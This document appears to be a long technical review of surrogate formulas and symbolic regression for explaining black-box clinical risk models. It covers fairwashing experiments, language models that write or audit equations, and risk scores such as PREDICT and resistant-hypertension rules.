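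Research on training one neural network to imitate another also shows that closer imitation does not always make a model more accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that the student network often matches its teacher surprisingly poorly. When the two have the same design, the student can predict new cases better because of this mismatch. When the teacher is a large ensemble that is much more accurate than the student, closer imitation improves the student's predictions. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

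A surrogate can be closer to reality than the model it approximates, because an analyst who restricts the form of the formula adds information. This is probably why the Lorenz formulas predicted new trajectories better than their network did. Taylor and colleagues' proposed axiom, that a surrogate is always further from reality than its model because it learns only from that model's outputs, is therefore too strong.

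Plotting fit against length shows how much accuracy a shorter formula loses. In the running example, a constant has an R² of 0, a linear formula in *a* alone (five nodes) has 0.70, and a linear formula in both inputs (nine nodes) has 0.983. The best nine-node product reaches 0.998, and the exact formula needs eleven nodes. Most of the improvement in R² comes before the interaction appears. The last two nodes add only 0.002, but they raise the interaction's coefficient from 1 to 1.5.

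In published results, too, the gains from added complexity tend to level off early, as with Symbolic Pursuit's short surrogates and Bagrow and Bongard's much smaller network for concrete strength. These results are averages, so they could hide the same kind of error in a corner of the input space.

A formula can also be too long to be readable. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* suggests that formulas longer than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may be hard to read, and questions whether symbolic regression is worthwhile when only a long formula fits. By that standard, a surrogate with 128 terms, like those a language model wrote in work covered in the next section, is too long to be readable, even though it is explicit.

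*rEGGression* (2025), which describes a tool for exploring the results of a search, notes that showing the whole Pareto front leaves the user to balance accuracy against complexity. One way to choose is to set a limit on worst-case error and take the shortest formula within it. With a limit of 0.2 in log-odds, the nine-node line in the example would fail with an error of 0.375, and the nine-node product would pass with 0.125.

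### Rudin's argument against surrogates

The best-known objection to the whole approach comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that does not match the model everywhere is wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot tell which cases those are.
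2. An explanation that matches the model everywhere is equivalent to it, so nobody needs the black box.
3. When the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes.
4. Developers should therefore build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

Rudin's main example for the third step is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. In data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. Models with more inputs also give users more chances to enter data incorrectly. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

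In another project, on failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's team gained more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. The pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues also fits this pattern, since its readable additive model had a higher AUROC than boosted trees. But the third step is a claim about what usually happens. Rudin accepts that some applications may need a black box, but reports never having encountered such an application in a high-stakes setting.

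The first step is correct, but an approximation can still be safe to use if its maximum error is known, as sin x ≈ x is for small angles. The objection is strongest when the developers report only the average error, because users then don't know how wrong the formula could be for a particular patient.

Another reply is that many people who need to understand a model cannot replace it. A regulator or hospital, for example, may face a proprietary score that is already in use. Rudin prefers a rule against deploying a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Until such a rule applies, an auditor who can query the model can still learn something from a surrogate, especially if the auditor treats it as a "summary of predictions", the term Rudin recommends over "explanation".

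Distillation can also aim to make the network unnecessary. If the network's computation reduces to a short formula, that formula can replace it, and the result is the kind of model Rudin wants. Rudin allows black boxes during development, for instance to find out what accuracy is achievable. The distilled formula then has to be compared with formulas fitted directly to patients' outcomes, because the network has added nothing if a direct search finds an equally short and accurate formula.

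### Many models that fit equally well

For most datasets, many different models predict almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and the set of all models that fit within a chosen tolerance is the Rashomon set. Ferguson and colleagues describe an argument by Jiachang Liu and Rudin that developers should search this set for the model people find easiest to interpret. A large and varied set is more likely to contain a simple model, which supports the third step of Rudin's argument.

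The effect also weakens conclusions drawn from the terms of a single formula. It creates a further risk with surrogates, because many formulas may match a black box within the tolerance, and whoever publishes the explanation can choose the most flattering one.

### Surrogates that hide an input

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how easy that choice can be. They trained random forests to predict income and reoffending. Their program, LaundryML, generated short lists of if-then rules that imitated each forest, while penalising unfairness. They defined unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people given a positive prediction. From each batch, they kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest and picked the most faithful one.

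| Dataset | Agreement with the forest | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

In a ranking of inputs by importance, gender fell from second place in the income forest to last in the rule list. The reoffending list is a less convincing disguise because it disagrees with the forest on about one person in four. Explanations of single decisions were easier to manipulate. For every woman examined in the income data, the program could find a rule list that reproduced the forest's decision and was perfectly fair among similar people. An auditor can avoid being misled by calculating unfairness directly from the black box's predictions, without a surrogate.

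Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations mislead people. Law students had said that a model for bail decisions should above all exclude race and gender, and include prior jail terms and failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that did the opposite, wrote three rule-based explanations of it, and showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one explanation.

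| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted inputs | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance. All three explanations were highly faithful by the usual measure, and the students had been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

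The explanations could match the model because other inputs carried information about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can even be perfectly faithful. If two inputs are always equal, the model can use the forbidden one while the explanation uses the acceptable one, and the model and explanation will agree on every real case. Only queries that vary the two inputs separately would reveal the difference. Of six more students who could explore the bail model through different explanations, including ones organised by race and gender, only one trusted it.

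Correlated inputs can also make a model appear to depend on a variable it doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still helped predict them after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in age. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, the race term in a linear surrogate could reflect the part of the age effect that a straight line misses.

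### Agreement on predictions and on reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared how well a surrogate matches a model's predictions with how well it matches the model's reliance on each part of the text. Their surrogates were openly available language models standing in for closed ones, not fitted formulas. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds of "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and used the change in log-odds to measure how much each model relied on that sentence.

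Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models could therefore agree on the answer while relying on different parts of the text.

Part of the agreement on predictions arose because both models answered correctly. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were much closer, at 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. Among those that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, to 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for deletions. Agreement on predictions, whether high or low, is therefore an unreliable guide to agreement on reasons.

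The additive surrogate in the running example has the same defect. Despite its R² of 0.983, its age effect is 2.75 at every blood pressure, while the model's ranges from 2 to 3.5. Anyone who plans to interpret a formula's terms should test them directly by changing one input at a time and comparing how much the model's and the formula's outputs change.

### Formulas that look different but are equal

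Two formulas can also compute the same function but look unrelated. Ferguson and colleagues give the example of Chebyshev polynomials, which can be defined with cosines or with powers and square roots. For degree 2, cos(2 arccos x) equals 2x² − 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A reader might see a cyclical process in the first version and a parabola in the second.

Coefficients can change in the same way. The example model can also be written as

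−1.125 + 2.75(a − ½) + 1.75(b − ½) + 1.5(a − ½)(b − ½)

The coefficient of age is now 2.75 instead of 2 because it gives the effect of age at the midpoint blood pressure, not at the lowest blood pressure as in the original version. Researchers who compare coefficients between two published equations need to check that both use the same zero point for each input. To check whether two searches returned the same function, they can simplify both formulas algebraically or compare their outputs at many inputs.

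### Whether people understand short formulas

Length is only a rough guide to readability. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked 334 people questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output at given inputs, and others asked about behaviour, such as whether the output could grow without limit. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted this equation to the result, as a percentage:

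readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × directly nested non-arithmetic operations

A sine or cosine lowers the score far more than an extra addition does, and nesting one inside another lowers it further. The formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)), from the search on the planetary transformer, scores about 65 with only five nodes, while the running example scores 73.5 with thirteen. When Virgolin and colleagues used this score instead of length in a genetic programming search, the formulas were at least as accurate at the same point in the trade-off.

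The score explains only about half of the variation in the answers and doesn't account for meaning. The factored version of the example even scores slightly higher than the original. The respondents came mainly from universities and social media, and none of the questions concerned medicine. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "interpretable" that many papers on equation discovery conflate: having few terms, and having terms whose mechanism someone understands. The survey didn't directly test either one.

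Understanding a formula may not help people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with two or eight inputs, with or without its coefficients. The models gave the same predictions for every apartment shown, so only the presentation differed.

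People who saw the two-input formula best predicted its output but did not follow its advice more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. People who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them, and the difference nearly vanished when a note pointed out the unusual features. People who saw the coefficients also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. The experiments did not test clinicians, but a hospital introducing a risk equation could try adding such notes and having clinicians make their own estimates first.

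## Language models that write equations, and equations fitted to language models

Genetic programming ignores the meaning of the variables, so PySR searches the same way whether an input is called age or x₁. A large language model trained on text that includes medical and scientific papers can use the names to guess which forms are plausible. Researchers have used language models to propose formulas and to audit black-box models by querying them. Language models are also black boxes, and researchers can also fit formulas to their answers.

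### A language model inside the search

Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, described a procedure that later systems have extended:

1. A program sends the language model a description of the problem and its variables, along with a few earlier formulas that scored well.
2. The language model returns new formulas as short Python functions, with placeholders for the constants.
3. An optimiser such as BFGS fits the constants to the data.
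4. The program scores each formula by its mean squared error and stores those that improve on the best so far.
5. The next prompt includes examples from the store, with a preference for accurate and short ones.

The language model replaces mutation and crossover as the source of new formulas. For the example model, −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab, it might first propose c₀ + c₁a + c₂b, which leaves a loss of 0.0156 after fitting. When a later prompt includes that formula, the language model might add c₃ab, because the medical literature often reports that age modifies the effect of other risk factors. The optimiser would then fit all four constants.

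A language model can also steer PySR's search while PySR writes the equations. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) compares these options on the Feynman physics problems. With steering, 95.8% of predictions were within 10% of the true value, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% when the language model wrote the equations. Steering also used about a fifth as much text as having the language model write the equations. However, results varied so much around these averages that the ranking is uncertain.

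### Guarding against recalled formulas

The equation a language model is asked to recover may have been in its training data. LLM-SR reached low errors on the Feynman problems in fewer than 20 rounds, which its developers took as a sign that the language model had memorised the equations.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems that a language model is unlikely to have seen. They made 111 of these by solving a Feynman equation for a different variable, so that a former input became the output, and discarding any problem that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

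The main measure is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems for which the formula has the right form, whatever its constants. The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. For the equations with invented terms, the paper gives a best result of 28.1%, but that figure is for materials science alone. Across all four subjects, no combination of method and language model recovered more than about 14%. Rearranging the equations does not fully prevent recall, since GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of them right without seeing any data.

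Newer systems score higher. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports the best results so far with two small open models, in both fit and accuracy. But in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) question whether high scores on the invented equations require a language model. They replaced the model with a fixed list of ordinary terms, such as powers, exponentials, sines and products, and added terms one at a time as long as the fit improved. In the table, a prediction counts as accurate if more than 95% of test points are within 1% of the true value.

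| Source of terms | Accurate predictions | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, variable names hidden | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Fixed list and language model | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Powers, products and language model | 58.1% | 10.1% |

The strongest published system in the comparison, *SR-Scientist* (2025), made accurate predictions on 63.6% of the problems. Variable names help a language model, but its suggestions improved the results only when the fixed list of terms lacked necessary ones. The benchmark's equations are new combinations of mostly standard parts. Most of the formulas that predicted accurately had the wrong form.

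*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research. The study first checked recall by giving the models only the variable names. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44% of the published formulas, the highest share of any model.

They then altered each published law and let the models query a noisy simulation of the altered version. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of cases, while the average for all fourteen models was about 12%. On one problem about light absorption, every model found only the published part of the law.

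On real data, GPT-6's formulas fitted about as well as the best published ones. But a good fit was weak evidence that a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas fitted the same data unequally well, the better-fitting one was more scientifically valid in only 54% of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. One formula fitted nuclear data well by including a resonance peak that does not exist.

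### Clinical definitions and scores

Aldeia, Herman and La Cava (2025), in *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension*, used a similar loop to write rules that find patients with a given condition in health records. One target was high blood pressure that persists despite treatment. The language model wrote a Python function, and a program ran it on records that a physician had already classified. If the function crashed, the model received the error message. Otherwise, it received performance figures, along with up to ten patients the rule had wrongly included and up to ten it had missed. The loop ran for up to ten rounds.

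The best rule, written by GPT-4o, was about as accurate on held-out patients as an equation that the symbolic regression program FEAT had found earlier. Aldeia and colleagues say their method needs far fewer labelled examples, because the language model sees at most 200. However, their method still needs labels for all the training patients to calculate performance and find the errors. The more detailed prompts also nearly gave away the answer, since they defined resistant hypertension by the number of high readings and the number of drugs.

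*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco, that builds risk scores from clinical notes. A language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient lost consciousness, and answers them from each patient's notes. A logistic regression then uses the patients' outcomes to fit a weight for each answer. The program replaces a question whenever a new one predicts better, and clinicians and data scientists review the result before the next round.

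One team used HACHI to predict brain injury in children with head trauma. The final score was

log-odds = constant + 1.58 × loss of consciousness + 0.73 × altered mental state + 0.25 × headache + 0.08 × head trauma − 0.22 × normal gait

The first version had an AUROC of 0.92, but one of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan. Many of the children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis. Another question detected whether the note mentioned a consciousness scale, which reflects how staff write notes. After the team removed the children who already had scan results and reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to 0.90. A later review found an AUROC of 0.93 at one hospital site and only 0.71 at the other, a gap that, like the earlier problems, was not visible from the overall AUROC. Giving the sites equal weight raised the lower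 figure to 0.80.

The final AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for PECARN, the rule emergency doctors commonly use. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PECARN is designed to miss as few injuries as possible. The team also saw test results between rounds, which can inflate later scores.

A second score, for kidney injury after surgery, had a cleaner test on patients from a later period. Its AUROC on those patients was 0.61 in the first round, 0.77 in the second and 0.76 in the third, compared with 0.67 for an existing score. Both studies sampled equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so the formulas can rank patients by risk but would overstate the risk for most of them until someone adjusts the constant term.

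The journal npj Digital Medicine published the work in June 2026. According to HospiMedica's *AI Framework Helps Clinicians Create Trustworthy Risk Prediction Tools* (2026), the feedback rounds took less than eight hours, and the next step is testing in clinical practice.

### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

HACHI and the hypertension rules describe patients rather than a black-box model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model can describe a model that someone else has trained.

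They used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. On the 11,749 who joined before April 1995, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network. Each predicted two outcomes from 25 inputs: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models, they made three copies and planted one flaw in each copy:

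- a subgroup whose log-odds are 1 too low, such as women who have lost half of their visual field
- a risk factor with its effect reversed, such as an irregular heartbeat that lowers the predicted risk
- a sudden step of 1 in the log-odds, such as a drop in the predicted risk of death above age 78

GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and submit its own inputs to a model, but it received only the resulting predictions and had no access to the model's internals or to patient records. The prompt did not mention planted flaws. Each audit had to return a surrogate formula, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

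For comparison, they also fitted an analyst's surrogate to each model by least squares, with two interactions and curves for the continuous inputs. The table shows how closely both kinds of surrogate matched the models' log-odds for the later patients.

| Audited model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst | Mean difference, GPT-6 Astra | Mean difference, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
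| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's, even though the analyst had the advantage of fitting on real patients' inputs. GPT-6 Astra's were also three times as long, with a median of 128 terms against 42, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better choices and how much from extra terms. Comparing them with a LASSO regression of similar length would help to separate the two. For the neural networks, the typical error of 0.269 is enough to turn a risk of 20% into 25%.

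Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.794 for both outcomes, and no other model, including the black boxes, did better.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the smallest effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

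Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of risk factors. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem to report, so the experiment does not show whether a language model would notice a kind of flaw it had not been told to look for.

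### Too many reported problems

The audits of the 32 models produced 1,132 problem reports, of which a program could check 1,089. To pass, a reported subgroup error or step had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds in the model's average behaviour, and a reported reversal had to appear in the average effect. Liu and Yang expected at most 10% to fail, but 60% did. They then looked at why:

| Result | Reports | Share |
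|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Present for some patients only | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports in the second row describe small steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions change in steps by design. The median step size was 0.15, and an eighth of the steps were below 0.05. GPT-6 Astra was mostly right that these steps existed, but few would matter to a clinician. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

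In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was first on the list. However, 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed problems. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of these runs, and in eleven the program could not find it in the model at all. A user faced with a long list therefore could not simply trust the first item and would need to check it, which takes only further queries and no patient data.

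### From the model to patients

A true statement about a model can be false about patients. In one of the flawed models, the log-odds of death drop by 1 above age 78. An auditor who reports this drop describes the model correctly, but stroke patients' actual risk of death does not fall when they turn 79. Clean models can also contain false patterns like this.

Liu and Yang used the outcomes of later patients to test the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra reported from the eight clean models. After merging repeats and removing established risk factors, they had 601 relationships left. They added each one to a logistic regression for the patients who joined from April 1995 onwards. They counted a relationship as holding if its effect was in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

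They compared these with candidates from other sources, including a regression scan, which searches the training data for the strongest effects without a black box, and the H statistic, which ranked the interactions in each clean model. The last column of the table includes only relationships that first passed the same test on the training patients.

| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on training data |
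|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% (34 of 103) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 30% (25 of 82) |
| Strongest interactions by H statistic | 348 | 10% | 23% (18 of 79) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% (2 of 17) |

Even if none of the 601 relationships were real, about 15 (2.5%) would pass by chance. Some real but weak relationships will also have failed, because detecting interactions requires large samples. The 11% that passed is therefore only a rough guide to how many are real. It is still low, given that GPT-6 Astra had selected these relationships from models with good predictive accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities also only weakly separated the relationships that held from those that did not.

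The scan's 28% is not directly comparable, because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. The difference disappears in the check on training data, which makes the comparison fairer. Several relationships came from more than one model. When each is counted once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's relationships held, and the scan had already found 16 of them. Training four kinds of black box and auditing them with a language model therefore added three relationships to those found by a routine regression search.

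This result comes from one language model and one dataset. The trial is also public and much studied, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included some of the trial's results, which would make the 11% too favorable.

### Whether access to the weights helps

For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also ran audits in which GPT-6 Astra could read the weights. The mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query the networks.

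This agrees with Liu and Yang's earlier experiments on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), they trained networks on data that contained a known threshold, a known interaction or neither, and asked GPT-6 Astra to find any threshold or interaction. With the weights in the prompt and no tools, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when the calculator returned only predictions. An outside auditor may therefore not need a vendor to disclose a model's weights.

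In another test, the training data left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying relatives home. The resulting network underestimated this group's risk. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs. A script that searched exhaustively found the same group in less than a second, except that it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

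Because the patients were simulated, Liu and Yang could also identify the networks' errors. Networks trained on data with a threshold in one laboratory value also learned interactions between that value and others, although the simulation had none. GPT-6 Astra reported these false interactions as faithfully as the real patterns. Three networks trained on different resamples of the same patients shared the false interactions, so a term that reappears after resampling may still come from the way a network fits a threshold.

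### Formulas fitted to a language model's answers

A language model that estimates a patient's risk can be distilled in the same way as any other black box. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with the older models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They simulated 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each, described every patient in words, and asked each model for the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They collected ten answers per patient from each model, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and then fitted a linear formula to each model's answers.

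The formulas differ in ways that would be hard to notice in conversation. The coefficient for waist-hip ratio, an established risk factor, was nine times larger for Claude than for GPT-4, and slightly but not significantly negative for Gemini. Higher uric acid raised the risk in the formulas for GPT-4 and Claude but lowered it in the one for Gemini.

Han and colleagues then applied the formulas to 357,113 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. Within ten years, 6.4% had a major cardiovascular event. The table compares the formulas with two established risk scores.

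| Formula | C-index | Mean predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 | 0.736 | 13.7% |
| From Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.740 | 11.8% |
| From Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.732 | 7.9% |
| Pooled Cohort Equation | 0.726 | 7.9% |
| Framingham Risk Score | 0.720 | 14.2% |

The three new formulas were created without patient outcome data, yet they ranked real people slightly better than the established scores. The language models had presumably learned much of the medical literature on these risk factors. The new formulas also had more inputs than the established scores, and the C-index rose as Han and colleagues included more risk factors. The formulas' calibration was worse than their ranking, since GPT-4's formula predicted about twice as many events as occurred.

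These results measure accuracy, so they do not show how faithful the formulas are to the language models. A linear formula leaves out any interactions between risk factors in the models' answers. The simulation also drew each risk factor separately, which would have produced some unlikely patients.

A second experiment, on kidney function, gave the clearest finding. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. The medical consensus is now against that adjustment, and the 2021 version omits it. Han and colleagues asked the language models to estimate the filtration rate for another 20,000 simulated patients, described as either Black or White, and fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to their estimates. The multiplier for Black patients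 was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

If a White patient's estimate were 55, GPT-4's multiplier would give an otherwise identical Black patient 63, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would give 67. Both are above 60, the usual threshold for chronic kidney disease, so the disease could go unnoticed. This evidence is stronger than ProPublica's regression on COMPAS scores, where race could stand in for part of the effect of age. Here the simulation varied race independently of the other inputs, so the multiplier reflects how the models used race. It describes the two models accurately, but not how kidneys work. Newer language models may no longer make the adjustment, which anyone with query access could check by repeating the experiment.

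## Risk equations learned from clinical data

Most medical risk equations found by symbolic regression describe patients' outcomes rather than a trained model. The best-known exception is the breast cancer example in the 2019 paper on symbolic metamodels.

### The breast cancer metamodel

Alaa and van der Schaar trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on the records of 2,000 breast cancer patients from the UK cancer registry. The model used age, number of affected lymph nodes, tumour size, tumour grade and oestrogen-receptor status to predict death within five years. In five-fold cross-validation, its AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, a public calculator that doctors commonly use for the same purpose. They then distilled the model into a formula by fitting the formula to its predictions.

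The paper's main text doesn't give the equation, its AUROC, or any measure of how closely it matches XGBoost. The AUROC of 0.833 is for XGBoost's trees, and a smooth formula could lose part of their advantage. The paper nevertheless concludes that clinicians can use XGBoost's accurate model through an equation.

Alaa and van der Schaar used the metamodel of XGBoost to rank the inputs by importance. They fitted a second metamodel to PREDICT, compared the two rankings, and concluded that PREDICT overestimates the importance of some inputs and underestimates that of others. This conclusion assumes that XGBoost's ranking is correct. They also mention insights into how receptor status, lymph nodes and tumour size interact, but they do not describe the interactions in the main text.

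The comparison with PREDICT favoured XGBoost, which was trained on patients from the same sample as the test cases, while PREDICT was developed on other patients. A logistic regression with the same five inputs, refitted to the 2,000 patients, would show how much of the gain came from XGBoost's trees and how much from local data, but the paper doesn't include one.

According to *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model* (2017), PREDICT had already met the American Joint Committee on Cancer's criteria for risk models and was the only breast cancer model available online with the committee's endorsement. It did not need a metamodel to meet those criteria.

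### PREDICT since 2019

PREDICT's developers have revised it several times. The first version, from 2010, used data from 5,694 women diagnosed in East Anglia between 1999 and 2003 (*Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool*). Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah rebuilt it using 35,474 cases and added the benefits and harms of radiotherapy (*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms*, 2024). This version, 3.0, also uses the year of diagnosis, smoking status and progesterone-receptor status (*Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0*, 2026).

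Rebuilding PREDICT made its predictions more accurate for younger women. In 3,015 Swedish patients aged 40 or under, the average gap between predicted and observed five-year mortality was 5.1 percentage points with version 2.2 and 0.7 with version 3.0, according to *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*.

The current version of PREDICT, 3.1, works less well for older women. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* (Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over. The table shows five-year survival.

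| Women | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.6% | 74.4% |
| No other recorded illness | 83.7% | 82.8% |
| One other illness | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| Three other illnesses | 80.3% | 66.3% |
| Five or more other illnesses | 77.5% | 43.3% |

PREDICT has no input for other illnesses, so it can't distinguish a healthy woman of 80 from one with heart failure and diabetes if their tumours are alike. The AUROC for five-year survival, which was 0.75, doesn't reveal this problem. The errors matter because a woman who is likely to die of something else has less to gain from cancer treatment, and Wolbink and colleagues warn that the calculator could lead to overtreatment. An earlier test of version 2.0 in older women found much better calibration, although the patients were different.

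Wolbink and colleagues could run this check because PREDICT's developers publish their code. The main text of the 2019 paper does not contain enough information to test the metamodel the same way.

### Six factors for resistant hypertension

In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted formulas directly to the health records of 1,200 primary care patients at the University of Pennsylvania, without using a black-box model. They wanted to find people who should be tested for primary aldosteronism, a treatable gland disorder that raises blood pressure and often goes undiagnosed. Guidelines recommend the test for patients with resistant hypertension. The formulas were fitted to predict whether a doctor, after reading a patient's chart, judged that the patient had resistant hypertension.

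Their program, FEAT, evolves a small set of features and uses them as the inputs of a logistic regression. In this study the features could contain only comparisons with a threshold and the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. The search had 331 inputs to choose from and balanced the fit against the length of the formula. Because FEAT gives different results with different random seeds, La Cava and colleagues ran it ten times, discarded the runs that did worst on validation patients, and kept the smallest remaining model. For resistant hypertension it adds up six terms:

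- 1.33 if the patient had more than one visit while on three or more blood pressure drugs
- 0.95 if the mean systolic pressure was above 128.6 mmHg
- −0.52 times the standard deviation of the yearly number of visits while on two drugs
- 0.49 if the patient had a median of at least 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs
- 0.42 if the notes mention hypertension more than 40 times
- 0.40 if the highest calcium measurement was above 10.1 mg/dL

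A hypothetical patient has made several visits while on three drugs, has a mean systolic pressure of 135 and once had a calcium level of 10.4. The notes mention hypertension 25 times, the patient has never taken four drugs, and the number of visits on two drugs was the same every year. The score is 1.33 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.68. The score is in log-odds, so the patient's odds of resistant hypertension are about 15 times those of a patient who scores zero. The calcium result alone multiplies the odds by 1.5.

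Turning the score into a probability requires a constant term, which the article's text does not give. Without one, a patient who scores zero would have a probability of 50%, which is above the model's cut-off of 0.40, so the model would flag that patient. Even with the constant, the output would not be a calibrated risk, because FEAT minimised a loss that gives patients with and without the condition equal total weight, although only 11% of the training patients had it.

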